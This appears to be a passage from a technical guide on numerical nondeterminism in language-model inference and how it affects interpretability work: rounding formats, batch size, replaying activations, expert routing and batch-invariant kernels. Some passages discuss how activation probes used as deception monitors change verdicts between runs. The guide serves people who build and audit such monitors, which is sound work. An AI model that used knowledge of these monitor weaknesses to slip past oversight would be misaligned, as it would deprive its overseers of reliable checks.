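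Du and colleagues found the same pattern in a model's answers. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 27 of 100 GSM8K problems in bf16 and 28 in fp16. Nine problems were right only in bf16 and ten only in fp16, so 19 results changed even though the totals differed by one. The rate depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Only 2% of results changed for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used its proper chat template and had 66% accuracy.

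These changes are a problem when a monitor blocks individual users or a researcher builds a case study on one transcript, because they don't cancel in a single case. They nearly cancel in an estimate of how often a model's activations indicate deception across 10,000 conversations. Khatri recommends judging a monitor by how often its individual verdicts agree between runs, not by its overall accuracy, and reporting the serving configuration with the result.

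A probe's ranking of examples also changes less than its classifications. The AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, changed by no more than 0.05 percentage points on average at any position. Rounding mostly reorders examples that were already close to the threshold.

### How the chances compound over a long text

A 2.1% chance of changing the first token is small, but a model makes the same kind of choice at every step. In Khatri's bf16 runs, changing the batch size left 25% of examples on different tokens by token 20. If every token had the same independent chance p of diverging, then

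(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.75

p = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4% per token. In fp16, 3.6% of examples had diverged by token 20, which gives about 0.18% per token. Extending both rates to longer texts gives these shares of diverged outputs.

| Tokens generated | bf16 | fp16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 3.6% |
| 100 | 76% | 17% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 60% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 84% |

On this estimate, changing the batch size would make half of all bf16 outputs diverge within 48 tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, so almost none of its outputs would stay the same.

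Outputs often match for longer than this curve predicts. For Llama-3.1-8B alone, Khatri's figures imply a divergence rate of about 1.2% per token, so only one output in ten should match for 200 tokens and about one in 400 for 512. Gond and colleagues, who compared single requests with a loaded server, commonly saw matches of hundreds of tokens in the chat version of the same model, and some outputs matched for all 512. For TinyLlama, at 1.4% per token, 97% of outputs should differ by the study's 256-token limit, but only 59% did.

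Independence fails because near-ties cluster. In the second half of a long word or a number copied from the prompt, one token is far more likely than any other, but the start of a new sentence may have several good candidates. Some prompts also allow many more continuations than others. Khatri gave the models film-review sentences without a chat template, and these can continue in many ways. Gond and colleagues used real chat requests, and a chat model's replies to those are probably more predictable.

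Differences between prompts can change how the share of diverged outputs grows with length. Suppose that half of all prompts never produce a near-tie, and the other half diverge at 3.4% per token. By token 20, 25% of the outputs have diverged, the same as before. By token 500, the share is 50% instead of 99.9%. Real prompts lie between these extremes, so a rate measured over 20 tokens doesn't reliably predict divergence over 5,000.

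### What happens to reasoning models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured long outputs directly. They ran four models with greedy decoding under vLLM in 12 hardware settings, combining two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two were reasoning models that could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the other two could write up to 2,048. The spread across the 12 settings on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, was as follows:

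| Model | Accuracy, bf16 | Accuracy, fp16 | Accuracy, fp32 | Output length, bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 points | 5.74 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 points | 6.00 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 1.30 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

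The figures are standard deviations, and those for length are averaged over problems. A standard deviation of 9.15 points over 12 runs means the best and worst scores were at least 17 points apart, though on this small test that is only six problems. On the larger MATH500 benchmark, the same model's accuracy varied by 1.04 points in bf16 and 0.12 in fp32. For the Llama reasoning model, fp16 did worse than bf16 on AIME'24, so fp16's advantage doesn't show up in every small test.

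On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's outputs diverged in bf16, compared with 2.2% in fp32. An output counts as diverged if it differs under any of the 12 settings, so the rate for two particular runs would be lower. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises the study more strongly, saying that reasoning models diverge on essentially all problems within about 100 tokens.

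Yuan and colleagues show one divergence in detail. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" won by 46.65% to 46.64%. The logit gap between the two words was therefore about 0.125 in the first run and practically zero in the second. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart, so the two runs appear to differ by a single rounding step in one logit.

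The number of GPUs also matters, because it changes how the model's sums are split up. In the same study, four GPUs tended to produce more variation in token probabilities than two. Smaller batches also produced more variation than larger ones, so researchers can't assume that a small batch is safer. Results from a batch of one are easy to repeat, but they aren't necessarily closer to the exact answer.

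Rounding differences can change which token a model samples even when the random seed is fixed. A sampler typically draws a random number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose share of that range contains it. If the first token covers 0 to 0.600, a draw of 0.6004 selects the second token, but if rounding extends the first token's share to 0.601, the same draw selects the first. On MATH500, Yuan and colleagues averaged accuracy over four sampled runs and still found more variation between hardware settings in bf16 than in fp32 for all four models.

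### Comparing bf16 with fp16 directly

Du and colleagues kept the GPU and batch size the same and changed only the number format. Across six models with up to 7 billion parameters and one with 12 billion, 49% to 100% of greedy outputs differed between bf16 and fp16. TinyLlama's outputs differed on 59% of the maths problems and on 64% and 70% of two coding benchmarks. When both runs used fp32, all outputs matched.

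Repeated runs in the same format also agreed completely, so random variation can't explain the result. In models outside the Qwen family, the median first difference came after 34 to 50 tokens.

The researchers also tested where token-changing errors come from. When the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other, they recomputed only the unembedding in fp32. Agreement on the maths problems rose from 41% to 63%. Rounding in the last matrix multiplication can therefore change which token is chosen, even when the activations before it differ by no more than usual. But in 29 of the 59 diverged outputs, the gap between the top two logits was above the 0.001 cutoff, and the researchers attribute those to error from earlier in the model. At batch sizes of 8 and above, the fp32 recomputation did not help.

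Runs that produce different tokens can still reach the same result. On the HumanEval coding benchmark, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced the same tokens in both formats on only 26% of problems, but its two programs either both passed or both failed on 98%. Most of these divergences are harmless to someone who only wants the answer, but they matter to someone who wants to explain how the model reached it, because the two runs contain different chains of activations. How to line up those chains depends on whether the researcher records during generation or re-runs the text afterwards.

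### When fp16 destroys the reading

For analysis, fp16 has the advantage of extra digits, and Du and colleagues found that it stays closer to fp32 than bf16 does. But its range is smaller, so a number too large for fp16 becomes infinity, and further arithmetic soon turns infinity into NaN ("not a number"). For example, if one entry of a vector is infinite, the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by is infinite too, and infinity divided by infinity is NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one bad entry soon turns the whole vector into NaNs.

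Every activation that Khatri recorded from Gemma-3-4B in fp16, at layers 17, 26 and 34, was NaN, and so were all the logits. This held for every dataset and batch size. Khatri cites reports from users who attribute the problem to the scaling of Gemma's embeddings combined with large weights after its normalisation steps.

The activations at layer 3 were still finite, so a researcher who recorded only that layer would have seen ordinary-looking numbers from a model that was no longer working. Those numbers still reflect the real input while the model processes the prompt, but they are meaningless during generation, because greedy decoding over NaN logits still returns a token, and the model then processes that token as if it were a valid prediction.

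Converting the recording to fp32 afterwards can't recover values lost during the run. The remedy is to run the model itself in bf16 or fp32. One line of code can check every recorded layer and the logits for infinite or NaN values. Another can print the largest absolute value, which shows how close the model came to fp16's limit of 65,504.

Overflow may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct differed between bf16 and fp16 at the first token on every prompt. Du and colleagues attribute this to "BF16 saturation" from training, but they also mention models whose activations become NaN in fp16. A broken fp16 run would produce the same pattern, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary rounding.

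### Weights in fewer bits are a different model

Batch size and compute format change how a program carries out the model's arithmetic, while quantisation changes the weights themselves by storing each one in fewer bits, often 8 or 4. Four bits can represent only 16 levels. If the levels nearest a weight of 0.34 are 0.3 and 0.4, the quantised model uses 0.3 for every prompt and at every batch size. Averaging over many runs therefore doesn't remove the error, and neither does repeating the run in 64-bit arithmetic.

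Loading a model in bf16 or fp16 can round its weights as well as its arithmetic. Du and colleagues separated the two effects in TinyLlama by storing one copy of the weights in bf16 and the other in fp16, but doing all the arithmetic in fp32. This raised the two copies' agreement on the maths problems from 41% to 88%. The stored weights accounted for the remaining 12 points, since copies kept entirely in fp32 agreed on every problem.

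*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compares 4-bit and 8-bit versions of several open models with their 16-bit originals. Accuracy usually fell by one to four points, but there were large exceptions, not all of them at the lowest precision. The 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14 points at detecting toxic comments, and the 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17 at classifying film reviews.

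They also examined neurons in the MLPs of the first, middle and last layers. The share of dead neurons, whose output stayed near zero on all the data, hardly changed. In Phi-2's first layer it was 21.5% at every precision. The number of salient neurons, those with a large estimated contribution to the model's answer, changed more. In Mistral-7B it fell from 1,487 at 16 bits to 1,113 at 4 bits, and in the first layer alone from 513 to 142. In Phi-2 it rose from 966 to 1,104.

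Singh and Sajjad report no drastic change that would discourage the use of quantisation. That is a reasonable conclusion about quantisation as a way to save memory, but a weaker reason to trust explanations carried over from the original model. Their neuron counts, like accuracy, can hide changes in individual cases. Two versions of a model with 1,000 salient neurons each may share all of them or none, and the published counts don't show which. The test of salient neurons also used a single set of yes-or-no questions.

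If the deployed model has 4-bit weights, the instrumented run needs the same 4-bit weights, produced by the same quantisation method. A probe trained on the 16-bit original may still work on the quantised version, but Khatri's results don't show that it does, because no run in that study used quantised weights.

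## Recording during generation or re-running the text afterwards

A serving engine such as vLLM generates text quickly but makes its internal values hard to reach. Tools built on Hugging Face's code are slower but make those values easy to reach. Researchers therefore often generate replies in the fast engine, save them, and then run each finished text through the slower program in a single pass, with hooks attached to record the internal values.

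In exact arithmetic, a replay with the same inputs would produce the same activations as the original run. In practice, the inputs often differ by accident, and the rounding usually differs even when the inputs match.

### What the replay has to match

The replay needs the original token IDs, because several token sequences can spell the same text. A model might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokeniser turns that word into a single token, which shifts every later position by one. Converting tokens to text also tends to drop special markers, such as the one that ends a turn.

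Rebuilding the input from a list of chat messages is risky too. Some chat templates delete a model's reasoning from earlier turns, so a replay of an earlier reply would lack the reasoning that led to it.

Positions and masks must also match. Zhang (2026), in *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, proposes selling stored KV caches of popular documents and describes what a program needs to continue from one. The model and number format must be the same, the attention mask must cover the stored tokens, and the new tokens must continue the old numbering. After a 3,774-token document, the next token has position 3,774, counting from 0. If the program restarts at 0, it encodes the new tokens as if they came at the start of the document.

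Zhang found that Qwen3-4B in fp16 produced the same 24 greedy tokens from a stored cache as from a fresh prefill. When the cache was stored in 8 bits, only 16 of 32 tokens matched. Some engines store their caches in 8 bits to save memory, so a replay of their output needs the same setting.

The researcher also has to read the right position. The activations at one token produce the logits for the next, so an explanation of why the model chose token 50 should start from the activations at token 49.

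### Why identical tokens still give different activations

Prefill and decode give the kernels inputs of very different shapes, which can change the order in which the kernels add numbers. A kernel might multiply 1,000 rows of activations by a weight matrix during prefill, but only one row per request during decode. Attention kernels also often split the stored keys among more workers when there is only one new query. A one-pass replay can therefore round differently from the original run, even in the same engine and precision.

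Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, measured the effect in a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5. The model writes three lines of reasoning, merges them and answers. On each of 200 graduate-level science questions, Lorup stopped it just before the merge, after 1,025 to 5,080 tokens. The same program then continued with greedy decoding from each of two caches, one left over from generation and one built by a single prefill of the same token IDs. In bf16, the two continuations differed on 166 of the 200 questions.

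To compare precisions on identical text, Lorup then rebuilt the first kind of cache by feeding in the saved tokens one at a time.

| One token at a time against one pass | bf16 | fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference between the caches, relative to their size | 1.2% | 0.0004% |
| Median of the largest logit difference | 0.44 | 0.0001 |
| Continuations that differed | 166 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Final answers that differed | 49 | 0 |
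| Answers that changed between right and wrong | 20 | 0 |

The two continuations first differed a median of 88 tokens after the restart, and never at the first token. Accuracy was nearly the same, with 93 correct answers from one cache and 95 from the other. Repeating either method gave identical results, so a researcher who checked the replay only against itself would have seen no problem.

Lorup also swapped the caches. In all 24 divergent cases chosen for this test, replacing the keys and values in all 48 layers made the model write the new cache's continuation. The same happened in all 43 divergent cases from a later version of the model. The cache is therefore enough to carry the difference forward, although the experiment doesn't identify which operation first caused it.

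In a smaller test, Lorup rebuilt the cache one token at a time for 12 newly generated texts. Both the cache and the continuation matched the originals bit for bit, which is the most useful result for researchers who need a faithful replay. This method is slower than a single pass, but here it recovered the state that the model had actually used. The evidence comes from a single author, one unusual model family and one GPU, and both runs used Hugging Face's library. A token-by-token replay in a different engine would still use different kernels.

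### Comparing runs on the same forced text

A researcher can compare a model's predictions in two runs by letting each run continue from its own tokens, but the texts may soon differ. With teacher forcing, the researcher instead feeds both runs the same tokens, regardless of what either would have generated, and compares the predictions at each position.

The usual measure of the gap between two predictions is the KL divergence. If one run gives token i probability pᵢ and the other gives it qᵢ, then

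KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If rounding changes two candidates' probabilities from 50% and 50% to 51% and 49%, the KL is about 0.0002. If the runs have written different sentences, the first might give "7" a probability of 98% as the next token, while the second, in the middle of another phrase, gives it 0.002%. The KL is then about 10.5, more than 50,000 times as large, and almost all of it comes from the change of text. An average over free-running outputs mixes the two cases, and the second dominates.

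When two programs score the same tokens, the average difference between their results is usually small. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated answers to 2,048 maths problems in the serving engine SGLang, then scored the same tokens in Megatron, a training program. For Qwen3-8B, the estimated KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.00064.

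*ParaTTT* (2026) reports a similar result for Gated DeltaNet, a design that replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size memory. In bf16, processing text in chunks and processing it one token at a time gave the same top token at 99.0% to 99.3% of positions.

Individual positions can differ much more. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) ran the same two token sequences through a looped model, which runs the same layers several times, one token at a time and in blocks of five. The largest log-probability differences for the two sequences were 0.73 and 1.33 in bf16, but below 0.001 in fp32. In bf16, the top token also changed at one position in each sequence.

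Small differences also add up when a researcher needs the probability of a whole reply. If each token's log-probability has a random error of about 0.02, the total over 10,000 tokens is typically off by 0.02 × √10,000 = 2, which changes the reply's probability by a factor of about seven. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports such a gap between a generating engine and a training program. The gap grew with the length of the reply in bf16 and was about 24 times smaller in fp16.

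Comparing two runs on the same forced text cannot show how far their outputs would have drifted apart on their own. To measure that, researchers also need to let each run generate freely. The position of the first token that differs is then more informative than the average KL divergence over the tokens after it.

### Does caching always change the output?

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, make a much stronger claim than Lorup. They compared ordinary cached generation with generation that recomputes the whole text at every step. They ran Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B in fp16 on 700 school maths problems, using greedy decoding and two sampling methods. The cached and recomputed texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. The differences disappeared in fp32, and they conclude that fp16 rounding was the only cause.

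Their own control experiment gives a very different picture of fp16.

| | Main experiment, fp16 | Control, fp16 | Control, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum tokens generated | 128 | 32 | 32 |
| Average KL | 10.7 to 12.8 | 0.112 to 0.122 | 0.000000025 to 0.000000028 |
| Reported changes | 100% of runs | "Flip rate" of 1.03% to 1.15% | None |

The researchers say that fp32 reduces KL by more than eight orders of magnitude, but that figure compares the first column with the third. The two control columns differ by a factor of 4 to 5 million, which is less than seven orders of magnitude.

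The paper doesn't state whether the flip rate counts tokens or runs. If it counts tokens, and each token has an independent 1.1% chance of changing, about three quarters of 128-token outputs should differ, with a median first change after roughly 60 tokens. If it counts runs, the contrast with 100% is even greater.

Dividing the control's KL by its flip rate gives 9.8 for Llama-2, 10.7 for Mistral and 10.9 for Gemma, close to the KL in the main experiment. The control's average of 0.11 is therefore about what we would expect if 1% of the comparisons involved different text and the rest were almost identical. In that case, the main experiment's average would also come mostly from comparing different text.

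Chodavarapu and Xu report that both methods had identical states at every layer after prefill, yet the median first difference came at the first generated token. This is harder to explain, because identical states give identical logits, and greedy decoding must then choose the same token. Perhaps they count from the first decode pass, one step later. Even so, at least half of the runs would have changed at a single step, and rounding doesn't do that in any of the other experiments described here.

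The activations also differ far more than those in Lorup's bf16 caches, where a difference of 1% of the vectors' length corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.99995. At decode step 1, the cosine similarity between the two methods' first-layer vectors was 0.49 for Llama-2 and 0.015 for Mistral. A cosine near zero means the vectors are almost unrelated, which suggests that the two methods were already processing different tokens, positions or masks.

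Mistral's greedy accuracy supports the same conclusion. It was 6.6% with the cache and 2.0% without it, whereas rounding errors should not give either method an advantage. The simplest explanation is a mistake in the main experiment that was absent from the control, though the published results aren't enough to identify it.

The results also conflict with the researchers' claim that grouped-query attention causes the sharp growth of differences at the start of the network. Llama-2-7B had the largest jump, by a factor of 105, even though it doesn't use grouped-query attention, and Gemma uses it but had no jump.

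The control result still holds that cached and uncached generation sometimes choose different tokens in fp16, but did not in fp32 on any of the 600 examples per model. Other tests are closer to "sometimes" than to the claim of 100%. *FlashSVD v1.5* (2026) compares cached bf16 generation in Hugging Face's library with uncached fp32 generation on 20 prompts. The first token matched on all 20, and the full 64 tokens matched on 14. Lorup's 83% comes from much longer continuations, and Zhang's short fp16 test found no changed tokens.

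Chodavarapu and Xu also inferred that the cache carries the difference, because patching the residual stream did not remove it. They left patching the cache directly to future work, and Lorup's swaps have since provided that direct evidence for a different model.

### Restarting from the middle of a text

Some experiments cut a finished text at a chosen token, replace that token and let the model continue, to find out which token determined the answer. Most published methods rebuild the model's state by prefilling the text up to the cut.

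Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested this shortcut in vLLM on school maths problems. At tokens where the top two candidates were close, Matteson computed a credit score:

credit = share of correct continuations with the original token − share with the alternative

The first pass resumed from the cache left by the original generation, the second repeated the first, and the third cleared the cache and re-fed the text as a prefill. All three used the same random seeds. In the main test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four continuations for each option, the credit's sign (positive, negative or zero) changed at 33.8% of eligible tokens after re-feeding, compared with 15.1% between the two resumed passes. Across six configurations and three models, re-feeding added 14 to 28 percentage points to the disagreement between repeats.

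Most of these changes were between zero and a nonzero score, and the average credit showed no clear shift. Conclusions from averages are therefore fairly reliable, but lists of important tokens are less so. When Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the lists from resumed and re-fed runs shared 68% of the tokens that appeared in either list. The lists from the two resumed passes shared 84%. All the differences disappeared with batch-invariant kernels, which suggests that rounding caused them.

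### When a replay uses different experts

Rounding can also change which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for a token. Suppose the router picks the two highest-scoring experts, and the scores during generation are 2.10 for expert 4, 1.502 for expert 7 and 1.498 for expert 2. If the replay gives 1.499 and 1.501 for the last two, expert 2 replaces expert 7. A softmax over the two selected scores then gives expert 2 about 35% of the weight in the layer's mixture.

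Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, again running the same tokens through SGLang and Megatron. About 10% of routing decisions selected a different set of experts, and 94% of tokens had a different set in at least one layer. On average, a token's set differed in about six layers. A study that relies on a replay to determine which experts handled which tokens could therefore get about one routing decision in ten wrong.

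The effect on the model's predictions was smaller than you might expect from those figures. The KL was 0.0015, a little over twice that of the dense Qwen3-8B. This model uses eight experts for each token, and a near-tie at the cutoff normally changes only the expert with the least weight. But in a model that uses one expert per token, a changed decision sends the token through an entirely different expert, as the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes.

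To fix this, Ma and colleagues save the expert choices during generation and impose them during the replay. The replay still computes its own router scores, but uses them only to weight the saved experts. In the example above, it would keep experts 4 and 7 and give expert 7 about 35% of the weight, as before. This lowered the KL to 0.00075, close to the dense model's. *Relax* (2026) reports a reduction of about 38% in the log-probability mismatch for the same model.

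Saving the choice of experts takes little space. According to *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training system that supports the method, the record has (tokens − 1) × layers × experts per token entries of four bytes each. For 8,000 tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 layers, that is about 12 MB.

These systems were built for reinforcement learning, where a training program reprocesses text that a serving engine generated. An interpretability replay has the same structure. But their measurements compared runs that differed in both the engine and the way the text was processed, so they don't show how often the selected experts would change between decode and prefill within one engine.

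### Interventions that last longer than their hooks

A hook that changes activations only at the prompt tokens can still affect every token of the reply. If it changes the residual stream after layer 16, the layers above compute different keys and values for the prompt, and the cache stores them. Later tokens attend to these cached keys and values even though the hook no longer runs.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) varies this duration by design. The study altered activations in eight open models and asked each model whether anything had changed. The hooks acted only while a model processed the prompt, not during later generation steps. In one condition they also acted on the question about the change, while in the other Ferrara removed them before the question, so any effect had to persist from the earlier text. The models' answers were no better than chance in either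 condition, so the study illustrates the distinction but can't show an effect passing through the cache.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did find such an effect. They steered the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct while it processed a fixed first exchange, then removed the steering vector and asked whether someone had injected a concept. When the prompt included an explanation of how a model might detect this, the probability of "yes" was about 0.8% without the injection and 39.9% with it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The text was the same with and without steering, so the difference must have come through the cache, though this doesn't settle whether the model was detecting its own state.

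Replaying that conversation without the hook would lose the effect entirely, because the saved text doesn't record the steering. Even with the hook on, a replay may not match the original run. With a six-token prompt and a three-token reply, generation processes positions 0 to 7 but not the last reply token, at position 8, so a matching replay leaves that token out.

| What the hook does | Positions changed during generation | Positions changed in a one-pass replay |
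|---|---|---|
| Alters every position it receives | 0 to 7 | 0 to 7 |
| Alters only the last position it receives | 5, 6 and 7 | 7 |
| Acts only on the first pass | 0 to 5 | 0 to 7 |

To avoid this, the researcher can save the list of altered positions and have the replay hook use that list.

If a new prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one, an engine that uses prefix caching may load the stored keys and values instead of processing those tokens again. A recording hook then receives nothing for those tokens, and a steering hook doesn't alter them. A cache from a steered request can also affect a later request that was meant to run without steering. Turning off prefix caching, or clearing the cache between conditions, prevents both problems.

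### Why gradient checkpointing runs hooks twice

Some analyses re-run a text to compute gradients, for instance to estimate how much each activation contributed to a logit. The backward pass, which works from the output towards the input, needs activations from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory on long texts. Gradient checkpointing stores only some of them, typically each layer's input. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the program runs that layer forward again to recompute the rest.

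The hooks inside that layer then run again. In a three-layer model, a hook on each layer's MLP would usually fire in the order 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1, so a list of activations that should have three entries has six, with the last three in reverse order. Storing activations under the layer's name avoids the ordering problem, but the second value replaces the first unless the code prevents it.

The two values can differ if the layer contains randomness. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training. PyTorch normally restores the state of its random number generator before it repeats the layer, so dropout zeroes the same activations both times. If the user has turned this off to save time, the second recording does not come from the computation that produced the output. A hook that adds noise from its own random number generator has the same problem.

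Removing an intervention too early causes a similar error. Suppose a researcher attaches a steering hook, runs the model, and removes the hook before the backward pass. When the layers are rerun during the backward pass, they run without steering, so the gradients don't match the steered output. PyTorch's default check doesn't detect this because it compares properties such as tensor shapes, which haven't changed. The hook has to stay in place until the backward pass has finished.

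For most analyses, the simplest solution is to put the model in evaluation mode with `model.eval()`. This turns off dropout and, in Hugging Face's models, checkpointing. If the text is too long to fit in memory without checkpointing, the hook should record only the first time it fires for each layer.

### When to record live and when to replay

One-pass replay works well for studying strong or average patterns across many texts, such as when training a probe on 10,000 transcripts or finding attention heads that copy names. Researchers can also rerun the same text with new hooks, or with slower code that exposes attention weights and gradients. Replay should force both runs to read the same tokens, because probe classifications change much more often when the texts diverge.

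Live recording is safer when the result depends on one close decision, such as a model's choice between two nearly tied tokens, or when the experiment continues from the middle of a reply. It is also the direct way to learn what a deployed monitor read. If live recording is too slow or the engine doesn't support it, feeding in the saved tokens one at a time is a reasonable compromise, preferably with the original software and batch size.

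If the saved text was generated with greedy decoding, the replay's top-scoring token at each position should match the next token in the text. Where it doesn't, the replayed model would have written something else, so its activations there are poor evidence for why the original model chose that token. A few isolated mismatches are normal in bf16 where the top tokens have nearly equal scores. Frequent mismatches from the first token onwards suggest a wrong template, position or mask.

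This check doesn't work on sampled text, because the sampler often picks a lower-ranked token by design. The researcher can instead save each token's log-probability during generation and compare it with the replay's, taking both values before temperature or any other sampling adjustment. For a mixture-of-experts model, the expert choices are also worth saving during generation, because a replay can't reliably recover them.

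## Making runs repeatable

"Repeatable" can mean that a run gives the same result when someone reruns the script, when the rest of the batch changes, or when the type of GPU changes. A setting that makes a script give the same result on every rerun often doesn't remove the effect of batch size, and kernels that do remove it can still give different results on different GPUs.

### The same result on a second run

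Most forward passes already repeat exactly if the batch stays the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) multiplies the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and gets the same bits every time.

When a second run differs, the cause is often atomic addition. Each of the GPU's parallel workers adds its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which workers finish first. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* tested a kernel that uses atomic addition on 18 combinations of matrix shape and GPU. On 15 of them, no two of the 50 runs gave the same result.

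Thinking Machines Lab names the backward pass of FlashAttention as a common source of differences between runs. A study that computes gradients therefore needs more care than one that only records activations.

PyTorch's deterministic mode, `torch.use_deterministic_algorithms(True)`, avoids algorithms whose results can vary between runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) combines it with other settings to make reinforcement learning repeatable. These include an older version of FlashAttention with a deterministic backward pass, a fixed method for communication between GPUs (`NCCL_ALGO=Ring`) and a setting for NVIDIA's matrix library (`CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG=:4096:8`). With these settings, two training runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves.

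Deterministic mode doesn't remove the effect of batch size. Another script from Thinking Machines Lab multiplies a row by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ by up to 1,669, in sums where products as large as a million mostly cancel. Repeating either calculation gives the same result as before, so deterministic mode has nothing to correct.

The prompt can also change between runs. Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date, so the same script produces different tokens the next day. In the tests behind *Accelerating the Mitigation*, up to 37.6% of prompts appeared to diverge between GPUs because of this. Using a fixed date or reusing saved token IDs prevents the problem.

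### How batch-invariant kernels fix the order of addition

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three main operations in a transformer that involve long sums: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention.

For RMSNorm, the kernel gives each token's whole vector to a single worker, even if a small batch leaves other workers idle.

For matrix multiplication, the batch-invariant kernel uses one configuration for every batch size and never uses Split-K. It also uses the same instruction every time on the GPU's tensor cores, the units built for matrix arithmetic, because different instructions can add numbers in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the kernel is about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Gond and colleagues measured a much larger gap for one of Llama-3.1-8B's matrices, with peak speeds of 194 trillion operations per second for the batch-invariant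 kernel and 527 trillion for the standard one.

Attention is harder because a single new token may attend to a very long text, which would be slow without splitting the work. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of each piece instead of the number of pieces. With 1,000 stored keys, an ordinary kernel might use four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another, while the batch-invariant kernel might use three pieces of 256 and one of 232 in every batch.

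The pieces also have to stay the same no matter how much of the text is already in the KV cache. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and a text has 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones. Processing the two parts separately takes three blocks and then two, but processing all 128 tokens together takes four. Thinking Machines Lab's version adds the new keys and values to the cache before computing attention, so it uses the same four blocks in both cases.

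The fix can also make one-pass replay exact, because it adds each token's terms in the same order in prefill and decode. Thinking Machines Lab adapted a training program to match its generating engine, and the two produced bit-for-bit identical results. An interpretability replay could also match the original run exactly, but only if the replay program and the generating engine use matching kernels throughout.

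To test the kernels, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply. With standard kernels, the model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were the same in every reply. After that, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

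### Current support in SGLang and vLLM

The flag `--enable-deterministic-inference` switches SGLang to batch-invariant kernels. LMSYS tested this deterministic mode on Qwen3-8B by mixing prompts in different batches, 50 times per test. Normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same input, while deterministic mode always produced one.

SGLang can also repeat sampled text. It adds random-looking noise to each logit and picks the token with the highest total, which is equivalent to ordinary sampling if the noise has the right distribution. A formula computes the noise from the request's seed, so other requests in the batch can't affect the noise.

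The first release of SGLang's deterministic mode supported only dense models, but *Deterministic Inference* now includes a mixture-of-experts example. The mode works with several attention kernels, though FlashInfer, a common one, requires prefix caching to be off.

In vLLM, the setting is `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta, but lists dozens of tested models, including dense and mixture-of-experts designs. The feature at first required an NVIDIA H100 or a newer data-centre GPU, but now also works on older NVIDIA GPUs such as the A100 and on some AMD and Intel hardware.

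Splitting a model across GPUs adds another sum whose order can change. In the 2025 release, SGLang was deterministic on one or two GPUs but not on more. Two partial sums always give the same total because a + b equals b + a, but the total of three or more can depend on how they are grouped. vLLM now uses a fixed order for any number of GPUs, except for arrays whose size isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. None of its tested models is affected.

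A researcher should still test the setting on their own hardware. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, a developer's post, describes a vLLM test that compares greedy output with and without speculative decoding. Even with batch invariance on, the test failed intermittently on L4 GPUs but passed on other hardware. SGLang provides a test that should report one unique output for each case.

The published slowdowns vary with the engine and workload:

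| Test | Result with batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, modified vLLM | 42 seconds instead of 26, or 62% more time |
| LMSYS, SGLang with its two faster attention kernels | 24% to 46% more time, 34% on average |
| LMSYS, SGLang with Triton attention | 45% to 55% more time |
| Gond and colleagues, SGLang | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second |

The slowdown in the last row is larger than it looks next to the others, because 36% fewer tokens per second means the same work takes 56% longer. vLLM warns that its mode may be slower but gives no figure.

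### Generating quickly and checking afterwards

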